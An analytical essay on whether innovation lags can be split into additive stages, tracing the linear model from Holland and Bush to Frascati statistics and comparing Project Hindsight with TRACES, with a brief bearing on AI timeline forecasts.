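# Can innovation lags be divided into stages? The linear model, its critics and AI timelines

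## The linear model and where it came from

The linear model of innovation is the view that new technology passes through research, development, production and diffusion into general use, always in that order. Fuller versions split research in two, so that basic research (done to understand something) feeds applied research (done to solve a practical problem). Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, counts it among the first frameworks for relating science and technology to the economy. Scholars have attacked the model for decades and many regard it as discredited, but it persists in official statistics and as a habit of thought. A forecaster who says that AI has finished research but must still go through development and diffusion, and who estimates how many years each will take, relies on some version of it.

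### The terms, with the electric lamp as an example

In 1928 Maurice Holland, an American official who promoted industrial research, drew up a short history of the electric lamp. The historian Benoît Godin reproduces it in *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)* (2009). The history begins with Humphry Davy in 1800, followed by an inventor named Starr in 1841, Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan in 1878, organised laboratory research from 1902, and finally mass production.

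An invention is the first working form of a new device or method. Davy, Starr and Edison each have a claim to the electric lamp, depending on how well it has to work to count. An innovation is the first practical or commercial product or process built on an invention. In this case it was a lamp that a customer could buy, with a generator and wires to run it. Adoption is one user's decision, such as a mill owner's choice to replace gas with electric light. Diffusion is the spread of the lamp through all the mills and houses that might use it, and the changes in organisation this requires, such as new wiring and new trades to install it. A lag is the time between two dated events. The lag from Davy to Edison and Swan is 78 years by Holland's dates, and the lag from Starr is 37.

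"Innovation" has the narrow meaning just given, except in the phrase "linear model of innovation", where it covers the whole process from research to use. In the AI debate, "invention" usually means a new method or capability, which companies later build products on.

"Stage" is worse, because it can mean a kind of activity or a period of time. When engineers developed the lamp, the activity was trying one filament after another, and they kept doing it long after lamps were on sale. The period was the years between a working lamp and a saleable one, and it ended on a date. Only the period has a length that a forecaster can use.

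### What a forecaster gets from it

The model is attractive because it divides innovation into steps that can each be given a length in years. Suppose past technologies took about five years to go from prototype to product and another twenty to go from product to wide use. Anyone who knows which step a new technology has reached can then estimate how long it will take to reach wide use.

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of the rest of a culture. Godin quotes him writing in 1937 that an invention needs a quarter of a century, more or less, to reach a perfected form and wide use, so one can anticipate its results some years ahead. The inference is sensible if people can recognise an important invention when it first appears, and if the delay is fairly stable from one invention to the next,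 which Ogburn's "more or less" leaves quite uncertain.

### Holland's research cycle

Holland had reached the same idea nearly ten years earlier. From 1924 he directed the Division of Engineering and Industrial Research at the US National Research Council, which the National Academy of Sciences had set up in 1916 to give scientists a voice in the war effort. After the war the Council tried to persuade companies to open laboratories. Its 1920 directory listed about three hundred, and the Council wanted many more.

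Holland set out a seven-step "research cycle" in a chapter for a 1928 book celebrating the centenary of the American Institute of the City of New York. The steps were pure science research, applied research, invention, industrial research (by which he meant development), industrial application, standardization and mass production. Godin calls this the first version of the linear model. One less formal precedent came from C. E. K. Mees, who ran Eastman Kodak's research laboratory and wrote in 1920 of work passing from a scientific department to a development department and on to manufacturing. Mees was describing how one firm divided its staff, while Holland presented the same order as a law of how industries grow.

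He argued that research shortens the "time lag" between a scientific discovery and mass production, and that this shortening is the test of whether research is helping industry. As evidence, he told the histories of modern industries (electricity, the telephone, the lamp, radio, electrochemicals and the automobile) and said that they "closely follow the successive stages in the research cycle". By contrast, he wrote, textiles, fisheries, and iron and steel had taken centuries to achieve what research had achieved elsewhere in a few decades, though textiles had recently cut its lag to under fifty years.

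It is worth seeing how thin the chronology is. This is the electricity case, as Godin reports it, set against the seven steps:

| Holland's step | His entry for electricity | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Pure science research | Volta, current electricity | 1779 |
| Applied research | Sturgeon, electromagnet | 1825 |
| Invention | Faraday, dynamo | 1831 |
| Industrial research | Siemens | none |
| Industrial application | Edison | none |
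| Standardization | no entry | none |
| Mass production | the modern industry, valued at $25 billion | none |

The list gives no dates from the point where industry takes over, the part that mattered most to Holland's case. The first date is also about twenty years too early for Volta's battery, an error that could be Holland's or a copyist's. Each date marks something one man did, so the list doesn't show how long applied research on electricity lasted or when, if ever, it stopped.

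The lamp fits the cycle even less well. The cycle puts industrial research before industrial application, but in Holland's own history of the lamp, industrial research starts in 1902, twenty years after Edison's company began selling electric light to customers in Manhattan.

The choice of cases is a further weakness. Holland picked industries that had already become pre-eminent, so his cases could not include an industry that built laboratories but did not succeed. He had a reason to pick successful industries, because the division set out to "sell the research idea" to executives, trade associations and the public, according to the Council's official historian, whom Godin quotes. Holland expected bankers to start asking about a firm's research policy before granting a loan. After surveying 1,600 corporations during the Depression, he concluded that companies had kept up their research spending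 remarkably well, even though the figures from the 231 that answered showed it declining.

The research cycle could still be accurate, but all this makes it weak evidence for a timetable. Holland, however, wrote in 1928 that there was "no surer method of forecasting industrial futures than study of the time lag". Forecasting from staged lags is therefore as old as the linear model, and it began as part of a sales campaign.

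### What Bush wrote

Many writers instead attribute the model to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of American wartime science. In his July 1945 report to the president, *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), he asked the government to pay for basic research in peacetime.

Bush's main claim is that new products depend on new principles and conceptions, which come from basic research. He argued that industrial progress would eventually stagnate if a country neglected basic research for long. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress", a phrase that is still quoted. The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds such work, reissued Bush's report for its own seventieth anniversary in 2020, and the director's foreword opens with that line.

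Bush's claim that applications depend on basic research is weaker than a claim that the two follow a set sequence, though. His favourite metaphor was "scientific capital", a fund created by basic research on which practical applications draw. People can draw on such a fund at any time and in any order, even decades after the research was done. He also stressed the "variety of paths" by which basic science leads to useful results. He noted that many important discoveries came out of experiments with quite different aims, and that nobody can predict what a particular investigation will yield. Much of the wartime research he had overseen applied existing knowledge. He added that American mechanics in the nineteenth century had made great advances by building on European discoveries, so research and its application did not even have to happen in the same country.

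Bush does not list stages or give a typical length for any of them. He comes closest in his pages on medicine, where he says new treatments usually start from basic studies and then go through a "development phase" before doctors can use them. His example is penicillin. Because the government coordinated and supported the work, he says, factories were producing the drug in quantity, and army doctors were using it, far sooner than they would have been otherwise. He does not estimate how much time this saved. But if he is even roughly right, the length of the development phase depended on how much coordination and support the work received, and an average taken from peacetime drugs would have misled a forecaster in 1941.

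Godin rejects the claim that Bush originated the linear model. *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* (Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel, 2013) also rejects it, finding that the model's roots are older than Bush's report. Holland's chapter settles the point, since it appeared seventeen years before the report and is far more explicit about the order of the stages.

### Maclaurin, and a second sequence

Godin credits the first serious theory to W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Maclaurin had spent years studying the history of the radio industry, where he found steps much like Holland's but documented them far better. By 1953 his sequence was pure science, invention, innovation, finance, and acceptance or diffusion. Finance, which Holland's list had left out, is an unusual entry. It covers the capital that a new product needs for new firms and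 plants.

Maclaurin also proposed statistics for each step, which Godin (2013) lists in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*. For pure science he suggested major contributions, prizes and budgets; for invention, patents and numbers of research workers; for innovation, figures on sales, productivity and investment; and for finance, the number of new firms each year and their capital. For diffusion he suggested growth curves and the time required for mass acceptance, which is the only duration on the list.

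By adding diffusion at the end, Maclaurin also joined two lines of thought with separate histories. Godin's main contribution in the 2013 paper is to distinguish them. The sequence from research to production came out of management and economics, and it explains where inventions come from. The sequence from invention to diffusion is at least as old, and it came from anthropologists who were trying to explain why distant peoples have similar tools and customs.

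From the late nineteenth century into the 1920s, anthropologists argued over invention and diffusion. Some held that human minds work alike everywhere, so different peoples invent the same things independently. Others held that invention is rare and that any people gets most of what it has from its neighbours. Several American anthropologists then kept both ideas by putting them in order. In 1923 Clark Wissler described invention followed by diffusion, and Roland Dixon in 1928 and Ralph Linton in 1936 added discovery as the first step. Godin says that invention and diffusion began as two concepts for analysing culture, then became a dichotomy and later a sequence.

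Many of the anthropologists who argued over invention and diffusion denied that diffusion was mere copying. Bronisław Malinowski held that a people who take up a foreign trait always readapt it, in "a truly creative process". On that view, invention continues during diffusion, a point that is lost when the two are treated as successive stages.

Sociologists and economists divided the second sequence into different stages. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who made diffusion a field of study in 1962, followed the individual adopter through awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption. In 1968 the economist Edwin Mansfield used the stages invention, innovation, imitation and diffusion, and he considered only firms. He used "imitation" for a firm's use of the new technology and "diffusion" for the replacement of old technology by new inside firms. Later writers credited the whole scheme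 to Joseph Schumpeter, wrongly in Godin's view. Schumpeter thought invention unimportant for economic analysis, and his own sequence was innovation, imitation and then the effects on the economy.

A published figure for how long diffusion took might measure the time for one factory to replace its gas lamps, for one household to go from first hearing of electric light to installing it, or for most of a country to have it. These times can easily differ by decades, which matters to anyone who collects lags from the literature.

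Forecasts about AI mostly use the second sequence, invention followed by diffusion. Forecasters ask when a system will have some capability, and then how many years will pass before businesses use it widely enough to change output or employment. Few ask when basic research on AI will turn into applied research, and that question would be hard to answer because one team may do both in the same month. Criticism of the research stages of the linear model therefore does not necessarily apply to these forecasts.

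### Whether anyone believed it

In 1991 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). He described the model as the idea that prior scientific research generates technological change, which depends closely on it, and he called this idea economically naive. Rosenberg had a stake in the debate because he and the engineer Stephen Kline had proposed the best-known alternative, the chain-linked model.

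The historian David Edgerton maintains that the linear model "did not exist", except as a target for critics. The essay *Linear model of innovation* argues more mildly that the model was once influential, but that nobody upheld it as strongly as the violence of the attacks suggests, and that a clear statement of it is hard to find. Sabers en acció's *Is our problem lack of knowledge or what we know?* adds that histories written to refute linearity often turn out to "show secret devotion to the linear model".

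By contrast, Harvey Brooks (1994), of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, says that a "pipeline" picture, in which new technology emerges from new scientific discoveries, had "implicitly dominated" much public debate on science policy. Godin also provides documentary evidence of the model. In his account, industrialists, economists and statisticians built it up over several decades, with no single author.

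Holland's seven steps state the model clearly, so the claim that nobody ever spelled it out is wrong as it stands. In a 1941 National Research Council report, R. Stevens of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little gave another clear statement, running from pure science through applied research, bench work and the pilot plant to production. Maclaurin gave a third. However, these texts do not fully support the critics' case. Holland claimed that industries pass through the steps in order, but in what Godin reports of him, he does not claim that nothing ever flows back from a later step to an earlier one. He also insisted that a great invention is a composite of many people's earlier ones. Godin remarks that no one talked of "models" in the early decades, and that later students of innovation applied the word. His later book, *Models of Innovation*, treats stage models and linear models as two separate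 kinds, so a writer could list stages without holding the stricter view.

The sequence is real and fairly old, but the strict doctrine (every innovation starts from a scientific discovery, and no later step ever changes an earlier one) looks largely like the work of its opponents. Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo similarly complain in *In defence of the linear model* (2010) that many criticisms rest on loose interpretations. Brooks's claim is the hardest to settle, because quotations cannot prove or disprove an assumption that people left implicit.

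### Categories for counting money

Even if the linear model has been discredited, or never really existed, it survives in policy. Godin's explanation is that governments collect statistics under headings taken from the model, and people go on thinking in those categories as long as the figures are collected that way.

The National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, wrote in its early years of a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which each step depends on the one before. The same categories were useful for surveys of who spent how much on each, but the surveys needed firm definitions. There were none in 1941, when Stevens reported "a wide difference of opinion" about where research begins and where commercial development takes over. Statisticians settled the definitions only in the 1950s and 1960s. The OECD, the organisation of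 mostly rich industrial countries, issued the international standard in 1963. It became known as the Frascati Manual, after the Italian town where the OECD's experts had met.

The manual sorts work by its purpose. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, while applied research seeks it for a specific practical aim. Development uses existing knowledge to produce new materials, products or processes, or to improve existing ones. What to count as research at all was also a matter of choice. Godin and Schauz (2016) describe how officials and others first extended the word "research" from universities to industry and government, and broadened it to include development, then later narrowed it again to work in laboratories.

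The distinction between basic and applied research also served a political purpose. According to *RIP*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Bush persuaded Washington that basic research was the government's job, which implied that markets could look after applied research. A distinction used to decide who pays for research doesn't need to describe what happens next, or when.

Surveys of research spending divide it into basic research, applied research and development. In a single year, a lamp manufacturer might employ a physicist to study how hot metals give off electrons, with no product in mind, a chemist to look for a filament that lasts twice as long, and engineers to build a trial machine to draw the new wire, while its factory makes last year's lamps. The firm reports their salaries under the three separate headings, although they all work at the same time. National totals may show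 that a country spends four times as much on development as on basic research, but they can't show that development takes four times as long or that it comes afterwards.

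## What must be true for a lag to be the sum of its stages

The lamp company reports its salaries under headings for different kinds of activity, and the order of the headings does not describe a sequence. According to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a new product.

A forecaster can add stages up only if they are periods that don't overlap. A sentence such as "research took ten years" doesn't make clear whether they are. It could mean that somebody was doing research in each of those ten years while other people were already selling the product, or that selling couldn't start until the ten years of research had ended. A forecaster who adds the ten years to the lengths of the other stages assumes the second meaning.

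Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, corrects a similar confusion in psychology, between a stage and the mental machinery that carries it out. A stage, in his sense, is a process that occupies a stretch of time. Someone reading a word may perceive a letter, then revise that perception because the neighbouring letters make it unlikely. The same machinery works in both stages. Likewise, if a company's research laboratory goes back to work on a product after its launch, the product enters a new period, in which the company both researches and sells it, rather than returning to its research period.

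### Five conditions

A lag between two dated events is the sum of its stages if four things are true:

1. Each boundary between stages has a date.
2. Each stage ends before the next begins.
3. Work does not return to an earlier stage.
4. The thing that spreads is the thing that the inventor made.

These are enough to describe the past. A forecaster who wants to carry a stage's length over to another technology, or to subtract it from the total, needs one more:

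5. The stage's length does not depend on the other stages.

Psychologists have worked on this problem for longer than innovation researchers have. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders measured how much longer people took to respond to a simple signal when they also had to make a choice, and he took the difference as the time needed for choosing. A century later, *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) made assumptions close to those listed above. It assumed that every mental process has a definite start and stop, that no process leads back to an earlier one, and that the experimenter can lengthen one process without changing any other. It did, however, allow processes to run at the same time.

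For new technologies, each of the five conditions fails in quite ordinary cases.

Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, call it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. They point out that a power station needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. The gain came from many small changes to boilers, turbines and alloys, with no sudden major change, so nobody could name the year in which the development of efficient generation ended and its diffusion began.

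Stages overlap in drug development. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) traced the history of olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia. They found that discovery research continued after researchers had completed several studies in humans.

Work returns to an earlier stage often enough that statisticians have a name for it, "feedback R&D". The Estonian Research Council's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) gives the example of an air defence system. Once the system works, the developer makes a small batch for operational trials, which do not count as research and development. The trials may expose problems that only new development can solve, and that work does count. If so, a record that marked development as finished when the trial batch left the factory would understate how long it took.

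The aeroplane is an obvious example of an invention that changed before it spread. Kline and Rosenberg describe the Wright brothers' 1903 machine as frail and economically worthless. The aircraft that carried passengers decades later were very different, so the lag from 1903 to mass air travel includes a great deal of further invention as well as diffusion. The economist John Enos found a similar pattern in oil refining, where later improvements to four new processes cut costs by considerably more per year than their introduction had.

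Synthetic rubber shows how the length of one stage can depend on other stages and on conditions outside the sequence. Chemists had largely finished the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars, so synthetic rubber had poor commercial prospects. The Second World War then cut off much of the natural supply. Wartime investment paid for development, costs fell as production grew, and a stable peacetime market followed. That market also depended on the earlier development work, which produced much of the fall in cost. A forecaster who took the wait between the wars as the normal time for developing a synthetic material would, without noticing, include the effect of cheap natural rubber in the estimate.

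Donders saw a version of this difficulty. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes him comparing his experiments to entering a room by one of two doors, doing something there, and leaving by a third. The time taken would probably depend on which door one came in by.

Psychologists can at least test whether two steps are independent. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word appears in and try to ignore the word, which may name another colour. Pale colours and conflicting words each slow people down. In the data Sternberg discusses, the two delays add when both are present. He takes this as support for two successive stages that an experimenter can slow separately, though not as proof, because other models also predict that the delays add.

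A forecaster usually has one history per technology, so the independence of its stages tends to remain an assumption. Nobody can run the history of synthetic rubber four times, for example, to cover each combination of war or no war and subsidy or no subsidy. Schweickert notes that even in the laboratory, a duration found by subtraction is hard to check, because the experimenter would have to insert the same process into at least two different sequences, which may be impossible.

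### The arithmetic

Let T be the elapsed time from the first event to the last, and d₁, d₂ and so on the durations of the stages. If the stages follow one another without overlaps or gaps, then:

T = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Now let each stage overlap only with the one before it and the one after it. The sum of the durations counts each shared year twice, so one has to take each overlap off once. Writing o₁ for the time that the first two stages share, o₂ for the time that the next two share, and so on:

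T = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) − (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ₋₁)

Both formulas assume that some stage is always under way, but technologies also sit idle, as synthetic rubber more or less did. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of time lags in medical research, treats waits as something to measure alongside activities. Years in which nothing happened have to be included in the total. The safest procedure is to count each calendar year once, however many stages were under way in it.

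Suppose a new product goes through four stages with no waits: research, engineering, scale-up (building the capacity to make it in quantity) and market entry (from the first preparations for sale to wide use).

| Stage | Years | Duration | Years in which it was the only stage under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0 to 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Engineering | 6 to 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Scale-up | 12 to 18 | 6 | 1 |
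| Market entry | 15 to 25 | 10 | 7 |

The durations add up to 34 years, but only 25 years elapsed because the stages overlap. Research and engineering overlap by four years, engineering and scale-up by two, and scale-up and market entry by three, for a total of nine.

A historian can remove overlaps by dividing the lag into periods, with a new period beginning whenever a new stage starts. These periods last six, six, three and ten years, which add up to 25. They would add up to the full lag in any history, because each begins when the last one ends, so the sum is not evidence about how innovation works. The three-year period labelled "scale-up" includes two years in which engineers were still finishing the design, and it leaves out three years in which the company was still adding capacity.

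### Taking a stage out

Forecasters usually divide a lag into stages so that they can change one stage and predict the lag of a new technology. The total alone can be found from the start and end dates. Suppose an old technology had a lag of 25 years, including six years of scale-up. If the new technology needs no scale-up, as with software that anyone can copy, the forecaster subtracts six years and predicts a lag of 19.

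Project planners have a standard method for working out the earliest date a job can finish. They find its critical path, the longest chain of activities that have to wait for one another, and add up the durations along it. *Best Practice 6*, from a scheduling guide by the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates this with the interior of a house. Workers spend six days laying floors. Then one team installs the kitchen cabinets in two days while another installs the laundry cabinets in one. When both teams have finished, plumbers spend three days on the fixtures. All the durations add up to 12 days, but the critical path runs through the floors, kitchen and plumbing, so the job takes 11.

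The laundry cabinets have one day of slack, so they can be a day late without delaying the plumbers. Schweickert's general rule is that if an activity takes longer, the total grows by the extra time minus the slack, or by nothing if the slack covers it. Three extra days on the laundry cabinets would therefore delay the house by two days.

Savings work in much the same way. The kitchen cabinets take two days, but without them the house would be ready only one day sooner, because the plumbers would still have to wait for the laundry. Planners call this one day the "drag" of the kitchen cabinets. Planning Planet's *Critical Path DRAG* defines drag as the time a project would save if an activity on the critical path took no time. This is the activity's full duration if nothing else runs in parallel, and otherwise the smaller of that duration and the least slack among the parallel activities.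 The GAO tells managers not to assume that an activity is on the critical path just because it is long or important, and adds that the path can change as some activities run late and others finish early.

The forecaster who predicted 19 years assumed that nothing else happened during scale-up. Market entry takes ten years, so a 19-year lag requires it to begin in year 9, when research still has a year to go and the engineers are three years into an eight-year job. If market entry can start once engineering ends, in year 14, it finishes in year 24. Removing the six-year scale-up stage therefore saves one year, because scale-up was the only activity under way only between years 14 and 15. During the other five years, the engineers or the sales staff were also working, and they would still have to do that work.

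Even the answer of 24 years depends on an assumption about what had to happen before the company could start selling. If it only needed a design good enough to build a factory around, it could have started in year 12, and the answer is 22 years. If it also needed a regulator's approval, which came in year 15, removing scale-up saves nothing and the lag is still 25 years. To choose between these answers, the forecaster needs to know what each step depended on, which a list of starting and finishing dates doesn't show.

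The forecast also depends on market entry still taking ten years without the scale-up stage. If the factories made the product cheap, and customers would have come more slowly without them, market entry might take 12 years. It would start in year 14 and finish in year 26, a year later than with the scale-up stage.

Changing the length of a stage raises the same difficulty as removing it. Suppose sales can begin only when engineering is complete and scale-up is half done. The critical path runs through six years of research, six of engineering, three of scale-up and ten of market entry, for a lag of 25 years. If scale-up takes four years in total instead of six, it is half done by year 14, just as engineering ends, and the lag falls to 24 years. Speeding up scale-up any further doesn't shorten the lag, because sales still can't begin until engineering is complete. If scale-up takes 12 years,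 it is half done in year 18 and the lag rises to 28. Adding six years to scale-up therefore lengthens the lag by three years, while cutting all six shortens it by only one.

### Who gets the shared years

Some writers on innovation ask a different question, which is how much of a lag was due to each stage. If stages follow one another, each stage's share is its duration divided by the total. With overlaps, somebody has to decide which stage gets the nine shared years. These are four possible rules, applied to the same invented history:

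| Rule | Research | Engineering | Scale-up | Market entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared years go to the later stage | 6 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Shared years go to the earlier stage | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Each stage gets half | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| All 25 years divided in proportion to duration | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 7.4 |

Every row adds up to 25 years, apart from rounding, but the longest stage is market entry under one rule and research under another, each at 40% of the lag. An argument that most of the delay comes early or late in the process can therefore depend entirely on the choice of rule. Scale-up gets between 12% and 18% of the lag in the table, but one could also defend 4%, by counting only the one year when no other stage was under way, or 24%, by counting all six years it lasted.

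Researchers have to make this choice in practice. One case that Hanney and colleagues studied was screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous swellings of the body's main artery. A study that they treated as equivalent to a mid-stage drug trial began in 1984 and reported in 1991. The next stage, the first large randomised trial, began in 1989. They counted five years for the earlier stage, not seven, because their rule ends a stage when the next one starts. This is reasonable if the question is how long it took for the next stage to start, but it understates how long such a study takes.

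Economists and mathematicians have tried to find the right rule through theory in a closely related problem, dividing the cost of a late project among the activities that made it late. Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa (2024), in *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects*, list several rules that others have proposed, including one based on the division of a bankrupt's assets. Their own rule uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each activity's share is the amount it adds to the cost when the activities join the project one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. Applied to the number of years in which at least one stage was under way, this method gives the "half each" row of the table.

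They prove that theirs is the only rule under which, for any two activities, removing either one changes the other's share by the same amount. But this makes the answer unique only for people who accept this property as the test of fairness. Somebody who wants to know how long the next stage had to wait has no reason to accept it.

In another example from their paper, the dates are not enough to apply the method, because the shares also depend on what people expected beforehand. Two activities run side by side, each takes seven days, and the project finishes one day late. Both had an expected duration of five days, but one could have taken anything from zero to ten days and the other anything from two to eight. A rule based only on the averages splits responsibility for the delay equally. The rule proposed by Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues assigns about 68% of it to the activity with the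 narrower range, for which seven days was more unusual.

The share of the lag due to scale-up therefore has no unique value. If market entry can start when engineering ends, the lag without scale-up would be 24 years. None of the rules in the table gives this figure. Subtracting each rule's credited years from 25 gives 22, 21, 21.5 or about 20.6.

### What a forecaster can still infer

The length of the whole lag can be measured much more reliably than the length of each stage, because it depends only on the start and end dates. If the boundary between research and engineering is unclear, moving it lengthens one stage by as much as it shortens the other. A forecaster can therefore give a range for each stage and a single figure for the two combined. An unclear start or end date is more serious because it makes the total uncertain too.

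When stages overlap, their separate durations are still facts about the past, and they still limit the total. If there were no idle periods, the lag is at least as long as the longest stage and no longer than the sum of all the stages, which in the invented example means between ten and 34 years. Removing a six-year stage can save at most six years if the remaining stages keep their lengths and still need the earlier work, so the forecaster's subtraction then gives a loose lower bound of 19 years.

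If work returns to an earlier stage, a forecaster can still add up the years people spent on each kind of activity, but can't assume that a completed stage will take no more time. Engineers may have to revise a finished design after the first trials, so a technology that has been through engineering may still need years more of it.

If the technology changed during the lag, the lag is still a correct measure of the time between two events, provided the forecaster names both. For example, the interval from the first powered flight to routine passenger travel could help with a forecast about another family of machines that starts out equally crude, but it can't show how fast people adopt a machine that already works well.

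When stages depend on each other, the stages of a past lag still add up to the whole, but their sum may not apply to other cases. The forecaster can then compare whole lags instead, asking how long other synthetic materials took to get from the laboratory to wide use. This still assumes that the new material resembles the old ones in relevant ways, including the price of whatever it has to replace.

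## How the choice of dates changes a measured lag

A whole lag is easier to measure than its stages, but someone still has to choose its start and end dates. In the 1960s two American agencies chose differently and came to opposite conclusions about how much basic research had contributed to modern technology.

### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department estimated that it had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know what it had got for the money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, gives the answer. It was written by Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project.

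Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment, including several missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft, two sea mines and a navigation satellite. Where they could, they compared each one with an older system that did much the same job, and looked for science or technology that the older system had lacked. They asked the engineers who had used each new idea where it came from, then asked that source the same question, until they reached the originator.

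They counted "events". Each event was a novel idea together with the work of testing it, and was meant to be short enough to have a single manager. In the report's worked example, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory spent about six months, starting in October 1957, working on a way to calculate a satellite's orbit from the changing frequency of its radio signal as it passed overhead.

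The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. They separated directed research, which starts from a problem somebody wants solved, from undirected research, which starts from a natural phenomenon and ends with a report to other scientists. Undirected science accounted for 0.3% of the events, or about two of the 710. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 article in Science, stressed that better weapons came from combining many innovations, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the older system.

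The teams limited how far back they looked, so this result is weaker evidence against government funding of basic research than it looks. If the older weapon contained a cruder version of a device, they went back only to that weapon's development, generally after 1945. Otherwise, they stopped at about 1945. They were more generous with scientific events, accepting some from as early as 1935, which Isenson called a double standard.

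Engineers developed Hound Dog, an air-launched missile, from 1956 to 1959. Under the rule, for example, no technology event on the list could be more than about 14 years old when they finished the missile, and no science event could be more than about 24.

Isenson also reported lags. The median time from a directed scientific event to its use in the design of a weapon was nine years, while some undirected events took 20 years or more. The second figure undermines the 0.3% figure, because if undirected research often takes more than 20 years to reach a weapon, a search covering roughly the last 20 years will miss much of it. The 20-year figure itself seems to rest on very few cases.

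Isenson more or less conceded the point. He wrote that undirected research had been of immense value on a time scale of 50 years or more, and that the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in these weapons would far outnumber the events he had counted. His count excluded those uses because the ideas behind them were too old.

### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which had an interest in a different answer, commissioned the study *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology.

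The researchers chose five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique chemists use to study reactive molecules by trapping them in a frozen, inert solid). For each one, they charted the history of the research events that led to it, stopping at the first innovation.

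TRACES set no limit like Hindsight's on how far back it could go, and some of its events date from the 1850s. Its ferrites chart begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, sometimes with gaps of many years, to the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

TRACES sorted events into nonmission research (done for knowledge, without special regard for its application), mission-oriented research (done for a particular application, before there was a prototype) and development. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. These figures make basic research look like the foundation of modern technology.

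### How much of the disagreement comes from the window

The usual explanation for the contrast is that Hindsight looked back 20 years and TRACES looked back a century. As a rough check, about 70% of the nonmission events in TRACES had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented events.

Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 are nonmission research. Excluding events that happened more than 20 years before the innovation leaves 21 of those 70. Of the other 30 events, at least about 19 remain if all were mission-oriented research, and all 30 remain if all were development work done in the 20 years before the innovation. Nonmission research therefore makes up between 41% and 53% of the remaining events.

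So a 20-year window lowers the share from 70% to perhaps a half. That is a large effect, but the window can't be the whole explanation, because a half is still far above 0.3%, or even the 9% that Hindsight credited to all science.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each study examined. Most of Hindsight's cases were improved versions of something that already existed, and the teams counted only what the new version had and the old one lacked. The science behind the first guided missile would therefore not count towards an improved one. The TRACES researchers followed new kinds of device only up to their first appearance. One would expect more basic science behind the first electron microscope than behind a lighter howitzer, so both studies could be right about their own cases.

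The definitions also differ. Hindsight's final report describes undirected research as work that was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. TRACES classified research by its motive. Suppose a physicist studied magnetism out of curiosity, but the navy paid for the work as part of a radar programme. Hindsight could easily count this as directed research and TRACES as nonmission research, although it's the same experiment on the same date.

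Isenson also counted every event equally, and defended this with the example of the transistor, which would have been of little use in a missile's computer if the other components had stayed large and leaky. This is reasonable for one missile, which would fail without any of its necessary parts. It doesn't work for a share of all research, because the transistor went into far more systems than an improved barrel steel did. Isenson accepted this too, and wrote that equal weighting holds only within a single weapon system.

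Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, takes Hindsight's side and accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit it in advance. TRACES does rest on a poor sample of five hand-picked innovations, and each team of its researchers classified its own events. But the main objection to Hindsight's 0.3% follows from Hindsight's own search rule and its own estimate of how long undirected research takes, so it doesn't depend on TRACES.

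A better defence of Hindsight is that its charts show fewer events towards the early end of the period. This is some evidence, at least for technology, that a longer search would not have found many more. But the thinning is partly a result of the method, because the teams stopped at the older weapon's development. They also relied on what hundreds of people could remember or find in old files, and had about three months for each system. Isenson thought they had found between a third and a half of the events that a more exhaustive search would have found.

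### A boundary that existed on paper

Hindsight contains better evidence on whether the date when development starts is a real boundary, though it wasn't designed to answer that question. A weapons contract has a date, so the start of development should be among the easiest boundaries to identify in the history of technology.

In at least three cases (the Bullpup missile, the C-141 transport aircraft and the Lance missile), the Defense Department began development after being assured that the necessary science and technology were available. Isenson concluded from the dates of the events that these assurances were wrong. About 41% of the events for Lance came after development had started, as did 60% of those for Minuteman II, an intercontinental missile.

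His explanation is that engineers judge a proposed weapon by extrapolating from experience, sometimes too hopefully, and then discover during development that they need something nobody has invented. A historian who used the contract date as the end of research on Minuteman II would put more than half of the research events in the wrong period. If the historian used the date of the last research event instead, the research period would overlap with much of development.

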